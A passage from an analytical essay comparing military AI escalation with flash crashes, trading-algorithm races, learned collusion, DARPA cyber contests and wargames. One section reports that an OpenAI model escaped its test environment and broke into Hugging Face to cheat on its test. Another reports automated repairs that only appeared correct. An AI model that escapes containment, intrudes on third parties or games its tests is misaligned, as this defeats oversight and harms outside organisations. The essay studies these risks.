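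Isolating the effect of the image software inside some Lancets would be even harder than studying a whole weapon, because newer versions also had longer range, more experienced crews and better reconnaissance drones. Ukrainian gunners were adapting too, hiding their howitzers under several layers of netting and moving away from them between shots. If a software update raised accuracy just as the gunners added nets, the hit rate might not change, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that neither had any effect.

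### The search for a runaway exchange

No published account of the war in Ukraine describes automated systems on both sides provoking each other into a wider fight before people could step in. This is unlikely for now because crews use machine vision to guide an FPV drone for only seconds, the attack ends with the loss of the drone, and a person has to launch the next one. Radios and jammers may respond to each other automatically at higher speed, but these exchanges seldom leave a public record and don't involve firing weapons.

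The war is also a poor test of the danger. Russia and Ukraine already attack each other every day with much of what they have, so one mistaken strike changes little. Altmann and Sauer worried about a crisis between two forces that have not yet started shooting, and the war in Ukraine can't show how automated weapons would behave in such a crisis.

The closest case occurred within one coalition during the invasion of Iraq. On 24 March 2003, the day after a Patriot battery had destroyed the Tornado, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot's warning equipment reported the lock as a threat, and within moments he fired a missile that damaged the radar. An automatic signal had prompted the attack, although a person launched the missile. The battery did not fire back, and nobody died.

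## Evidence from competing trading algorithms

Rival automated systems on stock and futures exchanges have reacted to one another within milliseconds for about twenty years. Investigators can look up every trade, whereas no war has left a comparable record. Strategists who fear a flash war usually cite the crash in US share prices on 6 May 2010, in which programs that mostly worked as designed produced a result hardly anyone wanted.

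### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The fall started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000, and all E-minis traded on a single electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that account at length and adds its own analysis of every E-mini trade. The following sequence draws on both, with times given in New York time.

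| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early afternoon | Share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close, and buy orders were thinning out. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sold about 35,000. Fast traders and other buyers took them at first. Some bought E-minis while selling shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. |
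| Shortly before 2:45:28 | Fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The E-mini steadied and then began to rise. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Some individual shares and funds kept falling. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. |
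| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop. |

The selling program was set to sell the equivalent of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A human seller would probably have slowed down as the price dropped, but this program could sell faster even if no new buyers had arrived. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be 9,000. If other programs doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the target would rise to 18,000.

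Regulators found that high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in the last 14 seconds before trading paused during the 2010 Flash Crash. Many of these trades were with one another, and the traders' combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

Kirilenko and colleagues classed traders as fast by their behaviour. Of more than 15,000 accounts, 16 traded extremely often and held very little for long, and these made up about a third of trading volume on the three days before the crash. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of slower traders with a similar business never exceeded 1,500. The two groups together therefore could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts, even if all of them had bought up to their usual limits.

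Speed and shared reactions mattered, but nothing suggests that learning did. During the fall, the fast traders' second-by-second purchases and sales followed price changes much as they had on the three previous days. They seem to have traded as usual in conditions where doing so made matters worse. The slower traders' pattern did change, and regulators counted fewer of them in the market. The comparison is limited because it treats the 16 accounts as a group and leaves out cancelled orders, but it still fits fixed rules much better than programs that were learning from one another.

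### The dispute over causes

CME's chairman told a Senate committee two weeks after the crash that the exchange's markets had functioned properly (Duffy, 2010). The data company Nanex later argued that the mutual fund's program had only posted offers for others to accept. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available. They also thought the usual trading link between the E-mini and a large fund that tracks the same index may have broken down.

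Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2014 version of their study that fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In the final version, they drew no conclusion about cause because prices and holdings influence each other.

Deception may also have contributed to the crash. In April 2015, American prosecutors brought 22 charges against the trader Navinder Singh Sarao for conduct that included spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he had placed orders for thousands of E-minis just before the crash. A program that treats a large number of fake sell orders as real will predict that prices will fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to two counts in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash.

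### How a five-second pause can help

CME's pause guarded against chain reactions among stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order. If such a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, the software stopped all trades for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction like the one that opens each day.

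The pause gave buyers time to see that prices were low and to place orders before the next sale, and it worked without anyone needing to know why prices were falling. Prices began to recover within seconds of the pause, though one event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. People hadn't stopped the fall in the preceding 13 minutes, although they had enough time to make a phone call.

The halt applied only to the E-mini, while shares and funds on other exchanges kept falling. The SEC said later that month that it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far. These pauses did not prevent another disorderly morning on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held. Pauses in some of those shares made the funds harder to price, so the safeguard weakened the trading that normally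 keeps fund prices close to the value of their shares.

### The race for speed

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) explains why firms pay so much for small gains in speed. The E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago, and a fund traded near New York follow the same index. Their prices move together over minutes but not over a thousandth of a second, because news of a price change takes time to travel. When the E-mini's price jumps, every offer to sell the fund at the old price is too cheap. Firms that posted these offers rush to cancel them, and rivals rush to buy.

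The exchange handles messages one at a time, which puts the firm that posted the offer at a disadvantage. If six firms are equally fast and one of them posted the offer, that firm's cancellation arrives first only one time in six. The firm recovers the expected loss by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone, including investors who take no part in the race.

Each trading firm has a reason to buy a faster connection even though the purchases largely cancel out. Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year, which goes to the faster firm or is split evenly if they are equally fast, and a faster line costs $3 million a year. If neither buys the line, each earns $5 million. If only one buys it, that firm earns $7 million after paying for the line and its rival earns nothing. If both buy it, each earns $2 million. Each firm does better by buying whatever its rival does, but when both buy,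 they earn less than if neither had. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, and microwave links were soon faster.

According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the typical trading opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but remained just as profitable. This is an arms race in the biological sense. Its overall course was predictable, even though nobody could say who would win the next race.

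Outsiders could not directly observe races between trading algorithms until Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data covered 43 trading days in 2015 and 2.2 billion messages. Each large company's shares had about one race a minute, or roughly 500 per trading day. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of all trading volume.

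Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the race wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price step, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races together cost traders about 0.005 per cent of the value they trade, or £50 on £1 million. They estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. This measured harm is a steady, modest cost, separate from the harm of a crash.

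Budish and his co-authors recommend replacing continuous trading with an auction every tenth of a second. All orders that arrive within an interval count as simultaneous, and everyone trades at one price. A speed advantage of a millionth of a second would then help a firm only if news arrived in the last millionth of a second before an auction, about one time in 100,000. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that such auctions should attract more standing orders and so make small flash crashes less likely.

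Slowing down also has drawbacks. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how Taiwan's stock exchange did the reverse in 2020, switching from frequent auctions to continuous trading. Trading became easier and prices reflected information better for small and medium-sized companies, although individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. A military that agreed to delay its automated responses would face a harsher trade-off, because it might respond late to an incoming missile.

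### Knight Capital's bad morning

Failures inside a single firm can look much like a contest between algorithms. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest American trading firms, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm traces the loss to a software update that a technician had copied to only seven of eight servers. The update reused an old setting that, on the eighth server, switched on a function Knight had stopped using years before.

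The old function was supposed to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough. Engineers had since moved the code that kept count, so the function never stopped. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them malfunction too. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to find new investors within days to survive.

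No rival had attacked Knight, and its system was not learning, but a rival watching its orders could easily have mistaken them for a deliberate strategy. The same kind of error could affect militaries that hope to win by updating their software faster, since each update gives it another chance to occur. A force that sends new software to thousands of drones over unreliable links will often have some still running the old version, and the two versions may interact in ways that no test covered.

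### Programs that learn to hold back

Learning programs can also come to compete less with each other, which leaves their customers paying more. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without agreeing to do so. In the best-known experiment, from 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning. Each program could see both prices from the previous round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, but they usually ended up with 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that full cooperation would have brought.

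High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to enforce them, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other program responded by cutting its own, and over several rounds both returned to the high price. Suppose each seller earns 10 a round at the high price and 6 at the low one, and a seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 once. If five rounds of low prices follow, the seller gains 5 and then loses 20, which leaves it 15 worse off than if it had kept its price high.

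Similar behaviour has since appeared in simulated electricity markets. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) found cases in which learning bidders kept their profits above the competitive level without being told to. Bidders in their model see the public outcome but not exactly what each rival did, which is closer to a military contest than Calvano's fully visible prices. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) reports that in some simulated markets, a bidder that broke the pattern faced a period of punishing bids before the old pattern returned.

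In trade execution, programs must each sell a large holding before a deadline. Selling quickly pushes the price down for everybody, so two sellers do better if both are patient, but each has an incentive to sell first. In a 2024 simulation by Fabrizio Lillo and Andrea Macrì, two learning programs ended up close to the patient outcome and away from the Nash equilibrium. The title of *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) suggests that memory is a cause of such outcomes. This fits the idea that a program can punish a rival only if it has some record of the rival's actions.

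The programs' patience may be less deliberate than it looks. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs in simulated markets could reach high shared profits in two ways. Some learned to punish rivals. Others got a few bad results from aggressive trading early on and then avoided it, even though it would have been profitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cites work in which seemingly collusive prices came from too little exploration. The difference matters for stability because restraint based on a learning error ends as soon as one program tries the aggressive option again and finds that it works.

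*Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that most of these experiments involve two firms running the same algorithm, and that in laboratory tests with people, collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. In a field study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted pricing software. They had to infer which stations had adopted it from how prices moved.

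Regulators take both crashes and learned collusion seriously, but their recent findings are mostly warnings. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators, said that widespread use of similar models and data could make firms trade in the same direction. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might act alike in a crisis, and might learn that market stress is profitable and help cause it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, financial firms described only 2 per cent of their AI uses as fully autonomous.

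### How far the comparison with war holds

Investigators could reconstruct the 2010 crash because every E-mini order passed through one platform, which recorded the time and account number of each trade. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash, and specialists kept disagreeing for years. After a clash between two automated patrols, each government would have only its own sensor records, perhaps corrupted by jamming, and far less time to work out what happened.

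Public prices helped to end the crash. Anyone could see that a share had lost most of its value in minutes, and buyers who thought the price absurdly low could profit by buying. Military networks hide their condition from each other, and nobody earns money by intervening when two patrols are firing too much. False signals are a problem in markets too, as the Sarao case suggests, but an exchange can trace a spoofer's account afterwards.

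CME could stop all E-mini trading because every trader had agreed to use its platform, but opposing armies have no shared system that could halt both sides. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades of 6 May. Governments cannot undo a missile strike, although the attacker can offer compensation and the target can choose not to retaliate.

Because the losses were in money, owners had set limits on them in advance. The analogy is weakest here, because a limit has opposite effects in the two settings. In the flash crash, fast traders stopped absorbing the sale once they held a few thousand contracts, and prices fell mainly because too few willing buyers were left. A flash war would involve an excess of replies, so a limit that halts one side can end the exchange, as it did in the drone-boat example.

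Trading firms also need a working market the next day. Two rival governments may share an interest in avoiding accidental war, but each wants the ability to disable the other's network. Learned restraint depends on both a shared interest and long practice. Calvano's programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a stable strategy, while rival patrols might have a few dozen tense encounters in a year, many of them involving new software.

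The market finding that applies best to military AI is that automated systems can produce a harmful joint outcome very quickly, even when each does roughly what its owner intended. The pressure towards speed also applies, because in both settings a slower side loses and a faster one rarely stays ahead. Market evidence gives much less support to the claim that interactions between military systems would escalate into war, since the trading programs in the 2010 crash were not retaliating against each other. It gives almost no support to the claim that learning makes escalation more likely. The 2010 crash apparently did not require learning, and in the collusion experiments learning led to restraint, though under conditions that two hostile militaries would find hard to reproduce.

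## Evidence from automated cyber attack and defence

Programs in a cyber contest are designed to attack and defend, whereas trading programs can harm each other but are rarely meant to. The organisers of a contest can also record every move. The main public test of this kind was the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven computers defended their own software and attacked each other's for about nine hours without human control.

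### Seven computers and 96 rounds

Each team had built a system that searches programs for flaws, proves they are real and writes repairs. The teams set up their machines the night before, and DARPA then cut off the teams' access. *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of the event, records 96 rounds of a little under six minutes each.

All seven systems ran copies of the same services, which were small network programs that the organisers had written for the event and seeded with flaws. Most rounds had 15 services. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring that they helped to design. In each round a system could:

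- prove a flaw in a rival's copy, by causing a controlled crash or obtaining a piece of secret data;
- replace its own copy with a repaired one, or filter the traffic reaching it;
- download the repaired copies that rivals had submitted in the previous round, and search them for flaws.

Each service earned a system 100 points a round, multiplied by three factors. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if the service stopped working properly or became slower. Security was 2 if every attack on the service failed, and 1 if any succeeded. The third factor was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies of the service the system had successfully attacked. A system that kept a service working perfectly, blocked every attack on it and broke three rivals' copies therefore earned 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 300 points, out of a maximum of 400.

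A service scored zero for one round while its owner replaced it with a repaired version, and it lost points afterwards if that version used over 5 per cent more memory or processing time than the original.

### When a repair costs more than an attack

Suppose a service works perfectly and its owner ignores attack points. The service earns 200 points a round as long as nobody breaks it, and repairing it in advance loses one round's score. Waiting loses nothing if no attack succeeds. If one does, an owner who reacts at once loses 100 points in the round of the attack and 200 in the round of the replacement. Repairing in advance therefore gives a higher expected score only if the chance of a successful attack is above two thirds.

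Rivals broke only 20 of the 82 services during the final, so systems would have scored better if they had waited for an attack before replacing a service, as Price and colleagues also conclude. One system replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them. Another usually waited for an attack but did not react when its repairs broke the service, because its team had removed the code for doing so at the last minute.

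*The Only Winning Move* (fuzzyll, 2016), a blog post, uses DARPA's data to estimate that a system that did nothing would have come third, with 258,500 points out of a possible 568,800. The actual third-placed system, Mechanical Phish, scored 254,452 and won $750,000. The estimate may be slightly too high, because some attacks that failed against repaired copies might have worked against an idle system.

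DARPA viewed the event more favourably. In *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (DARPA, 2016), programme manager Mike Walker called it "clear proof of principle" that cyber defence at machine speed was possible. According to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, six of the seven systems repaired a version of Heartbleed within minutes. The original flaw had gone unnoticed for nearly two and a half years. But fast repair did not ensure a good score, because a hasty or unnecessary repair could lower the score more than the attack it prevented would have.

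### How the winner survived its own failure

The winner was Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. ForAllSecure's co-founder David Brumley writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them* that Mayhem stopped submitting anything after round 40. The team asked for a reboot, and the organisers refused. Other accounts put the failure later. fuzzyll says Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too slowly, and Computerworld's *Mayhem wins $2M first prize* also describes it as disabled for most of that period.

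The scores that fuzzyll extracted show that the failure mattered little. The table shows their totals before and after the point that Brumley gives.

| System | First 41 rounds | Last 55 rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 119,224 | 150,818 | 270,042 |
| Xandra (second place) | 110,222 | 151,814 | 262,036 |
| Idle system (estimate) | 107,300 | 151,200 | 258,500 |

In the last 55 rounds, Mayhem scored almost exactly what an idle system would have scored, and Xandra, which was still working, gained only about 1,000 points on it. Mayhem won because it had an early lead and because its rivals could do little to a machine that had stopped responding. The result is poor evidence that an automated defence can keep working after losing a vital part, because it owes more to the weakness of the attackers.

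Mayhem then entered the human tournament at DEF CON, a hackers' convention. Walker had said that any finish except last would be shocking (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem finished last, although it was ahead of some human teams at times.

### Traps and self-inflicted damage

Some teams designed their systems to deceive rivals. One system added a false flaw to most of its repaired programs. Rivals could find the flaw by studying the program but could not exploit it on the contest's hardware, and several wasted attacks on it. More than one team hid a back door in its repairs in case a rival copied them, but no rival copied them. Price and colleagues found no sign that anyone had successfully exploited a flaw accidentally introduced by another system's repair, even though the rules let teams study rivals' repairs.

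The systems caused much of the damage to themselves. At least two seriously slowed their own machines with faulty repairs. Some systems restored the original program when a repair seemed to perform badly, and one of these sometimes discarded a good repair because a different service on the same machine was using up the processor. At least twice, another system replaced working attacks with random guesses and stopped scoring with those attacks.

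These failures were hard to foresee because the teams' own systems were complex, and their parts interacted in ways the teams didn't expect. Chaos was not the cause. The organisers had controlled the sources of randomness in their own equipment so that replaying a round with the same submissions should give the same scores.

The contest also offers little evidence about learning. According to Computerworld, the programs applied preset policies to the code they encountered. They reacted to each other, but unlike the warriors in Digital Red Queen, they did not evolve better methods from one round to the next. The scoring also included nothing like a government's decision about whether to retaliate, since a system could try to attack each rival's service up to ten times a round without penalty.

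### The 2025 final, without an opponent

DARPA returned to the problem with the AI Cyber Challenge, whose final ended in August 2025. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, contrasts the simplified programs of 2016 with the real open-source software of the new contest, including code that hospitals and energy systems depend on. Large language models had meanwhile become good enough to read and write such code. The finalists looked for flaws and repaired them but no longer attacked each other, so the contest tested only defence.

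*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the seven finalists' code and the official records. Each system worked alone for about 143 hours with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Systems earned 3 to 6 points for repairing a flaw and 1 or 2 for proving that one existed. Early answers earned more, and frequent wrong answers incurred a penalty.

The seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. On average, repairs took 45 minutes and each task cost about $152. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, while Zhang and colleagues later counted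 25, of which the systems had repaired 12.

Reliability again mattered more than cleverness. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Trail of Bits and the third-placed team were competitive early on but stopped making progress about halfway through. Zhang and colleagues think this was probably triggered by a very large program that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only ordinary methods, but used them reliably, would have finished in the top three. Some of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind the winning team, but the losing teams' own accounts describe similar breakdowns.

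More worryingly, many repairs only looked correct. The researchers gave the same flaws to two general repair programs, one of them Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Experts who read the repairs that passed every automatic check found that between 38 and 46 per cent were wrong. Some hid a crash without removing its cause. One stopped an image program from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The two highest-scoring finalists did better, with 16 to 21 per cent of their repairs wrong, though others did much worse.

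No opponent in the 2025 contest was looking for those bad repairs. If one had been, the repairs might have fared as badly as KataGo's defences did against newly trained attackers. A defender that repairs software within an hour may still leave a fifth of the software's flaws partly open.

### Whether repair keeps up with attack

The 45 minutes cover only finding a problem and writing a repair. Maintainers still have to check and release the repair, and users have to install it. Suppose 10,000 machines share a flaw and their owners update half of the remaining vulnerable machines each week. After four weeks, 625 machines are still vulnerable, and cutting the 45 minutes to five would hardly change that number. Releasing a repair can also make the wait more dangerous, because attackers can learn from it that unrepaired machines have a flaw to look for.

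In 2016 DARPA cited estimates that software flaws took ten months on average to find and repair. The 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge suggests that machines can now find them much faster. But neither that contest nor DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge measured how long attackers can exploit a flaw they have found before every owner installs the repair, which determines how many computers are compromised.

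In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test it was taking. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, describes the case in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. The model found a previously unknown flaw on its own and took 17,600 actions in four days. Hugging Face's own AI agents helped it notice the intruder almost immediately.

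When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, built-in safeguards against hacking blocked them, and they had to switch to Chinese models that anyone can download. This slowed their response, and they had less time to spare than the attackers.

No government or company had ordered this attack, and it hit a third party. It is close to the kind of incident that Triolo thought an American–Chinese channel would have to handle.

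### Who gains in the long run

Maschmeyer expects AI to help defenders more over time. He argues that defenders have to recognise an intrusion quickly among huge amounts of ordinary activity, which suits AI because it is good at finding patterns. Attackers with an important target have to be inventive and stay hidden, which he thinks AI does badly. The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates his point, because the intruder's thousands of actions made it fast but also conspicuous. Large organisations would benefit most, since they have the most data for training a detector.

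He expects attackers to have an opening first. Many organisations adopt new defences slowly, partly because their security departments concentrate on paperwork, and small firms already struggle with ordinary threats. In the later period, he warns, an attacker whose methods stop working once a defensive model has learned them may decide to use everything in one massive attack. Such an attack would be hard to contain, he argues, because more speed, intensity or control tends to mean less of the other two.

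The RAND study that described fog of war machines also compares cyber offence with cyber defence. Its main recommendations, in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), include using AI for "cyber resilience", the ability to keep working after a successful intrusion. Even if defenders gain in the long run, this advice makes sense only if some attacks will get through.

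Another RAND author, Sulmeyer (2026), is more worried. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* argues that most known cyber operations have had limited effects, mainly because they needed scarce human experts, and that AI will ease this shortage. Sulmeyer and Maschmeyer disagree mainly about what those experts contribute. If it is mostly labour, a team whose software does nine tenths of the work could run ten campaigns instead of one, but if it is mostly judgement about how to deceive a particular victim, the remaining tenth will still limit what the team can do.

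The Hugging Face case does not settle this. The model found an unknown flaw without help, which is the kind of invention that Maschmeyer thinks AI lacks, but the defenders caught the model. It was also trying to pass a test and had no particular reason to avoid detection. A state's attack program might behave more cautiously.

Defensive AI can be fooled as well. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that even robust learning defences may have flaws an attacker can exploit, and that relying on them could make competition between states more dangerous. Maschmeyer recommends traps that waste an AI intruder's time, and he wants defenders to test their own agents against the same tricks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviewed nine common arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, and found that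 AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. It concludes that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer, which seems right, since a bank with a thousand security staff and a rural hospital with one may get opposite results against the same attacker.

### NotPetya and damage that nobody answered

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya struck Ukraine and spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military, said the attack was part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and estimated the damage at billions of dollars.

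A malware outbreak grows or dies away depending on how many new infections each infection causes, much as the drone boats' exchange of fire depended on how many shots each shot drew in reply. But the boats replied according to rules that each side had chosen, whereas the spread of malware depends on how many vulnerable machines are connected to each other. NotPetya did not need to learn in order to spread. Nor did it need retaliation, so Maersk could not have reduced the damage by showing restraint.

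The remedies differ for the same reason. Limits on automatic replies can end an exchange of fire, but containing an outbreak takes separated networks, repaired software and good backups. Spillover could still lead to escalation if a government whose ports or hospitals stopped working mistook the disruption for a deliberate attack and retaliated. People would probably take days to make that decision, which would give them time to investigate.

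Such damage can also occur long after a program is released, and a ceasefire would not prevent it. WannaCry, another program that spread around the world in 2017, stopped chip production at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for several days in 2018 after a supplier brought in an infected tool (Sablak, 2025, *Where Does the Cyber Arms Race Lead to*).

### What changes when the target is a radar

Software is easy to copy. In 2016 Michael Stevenson, who led the Deep Red team, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Supercomputers Seek and Destroy Software Bugs in DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge* that a system that found a flaw in one part of a network should be able to repair it throughout. A sensing-and-strike network can do this only in part. An army can send a new recognition model to a thousand drones overnight if their links work, but a software update can't replace their antennas or stop a hill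 from blocking a radar's view. Cyber contests therefore make adaptation look faster and more complete than it would be in most of a war.

Taking equipment out of service is also riskier when missiles may be on the way. In the 2016 final, a team that repaired a service lost one round's points, and the service then came back. An air-defence radar that is offline for an hour may let through an attack that destroys it. Its commander therefore has even more reason than Mayhem's designers to delay a repair until somebody exploits the flaw, but by then it may be too late to make the repair.

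A cyber attack can also lose its value after its first use, because the victim can study it and fix the flaw everywhere. Most physical weapons lose their value more slowly. Netting and dispersal reduce the damage from artillery, but shells still work against an enemy who has known about them for a century. An attacker who knows of a secret flaw therefore has a motive to save it for an important day. British commanders held back their radar-blinding foil in 1942 for a similar reason. Once war looks likely, the attacker has a motive to use the flaw before a routine update closes it. This gives both sides a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if people make every decision slowly.

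Shared software can make many systems fail at once. Suppose each of 100 radars has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more radars fail in the same week is about 1 in 300. If all 100 run the same program and fail only because of a flaw in it, the average number of failures is the same, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that every radar fails at once. An enemy who finds the flaw can choose when to exploit it. A military can reduce this risk by buying several different systems, but it has to test and update each of them separately.

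Common software helps the defender too, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. In the 2025 final, one program contained five versions of the same mistake, and some systems wrote a repair that fixed all five, including some they had not proved to exist. But rival militaries may rely on the same open-source programs, which makes a repair hard to keep private. An army that finds a flaw in such a program can publish the repair and protect the enemy as well, or keep the flaw secret as a weapon and leave its own machines exposed to anyone else who finds it.

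## Wargames and simulated crises

In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis, choose moves and see what follows. The central question is whether a hostile act justifies war, a question that the programs in the trading and cyber contests never faced. Most players are experienced officials and officers, but researchers have recently given the same roles to large language models. Researchers can also use wargames to study a standoff between two forces with automated weapons before fighting starts, which they cannot do with the war in Ukraine.

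### An experiment with 29 players

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a randomised experiment from early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, all played Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Green's nuclear rival, Purple. Their orders were to deter Purple while limiting the risk of a wider war.

CSIS assigned the players at random to two groups in separate rooms. Only their intelligence briefings differed. One group learned how much Purple used AI in its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

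In the first round, each player picked three responses to the crisis from a menu of 24. The menu had six each of diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (forceful). The groups showed no statistically significant difference in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful these were. No player relied on military options alone.

The two groups may have differed in style. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest grade ten times, compared with four times in the other group, because they expected Purple's network to notice a faint signal. Players who didn't know chose grade 3 in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent among those who did, apparently to probe how Purple would react. But these are only two of the six grades, and the overall comparison found no significant difference, so chance may explain the pattern.

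In the second round, Purple's missiles hit two Orange bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, Purple struck across the region, hitting Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players now chose a military response and a part of Purple's network to attack: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons.

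The groups' choices of target did not differ significantly either, but their reasons did. Players who knew that Purple used AI discussed attacking its decision-making, for example by feeding false information to the software that advised its leaders. They hoped this would slow the crisis and give people time to think. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. Players who didn't know about the AI preferred to attack weapons, since a strike on a few launchers is quick, visible and easy to limit.

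Some players in the second group also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its models working from old data and giving even worse advice. The Chinese plans to attack data, algorithms and computing power at once carry the same risk.

One significant difference appeared in the third round, when the players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose more aggressive conventional attacks, though below the nuclear threshold. They argued that a hard blow would end the crisis sooner and make up for their poor intelligence. The two groups' ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly.

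### Why the null result is weak

The experiment had only about 15 players in each group, so it could reliably detect only very large effects. Even if not knowing about a rival's AI doubled the share of players who chose a forceful option, from 30 to 60 per cent, a standard test would miss the difference more than half the time. The null results therefore do not show that the groups behaved alike. Players also discussed the crisis within their group, so one persuasive colonel could have swayed several answers.

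The significant result also calls for caution, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If the briefing had no effect, six independent comparisons would still have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant difference.

Larger games are possible. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used 580 players to study whether uncertainty about new technology leads to early attack or restraint, although it focused on cyber weapons, not AI.

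CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but both groups of players in its experiment faced a rival with AI. The experiment therefore tested the effect of what players knew about the AI rather than the effect of the AI itself. CSIS acknowledges that future games should vary the level of AI and include a rival with none.

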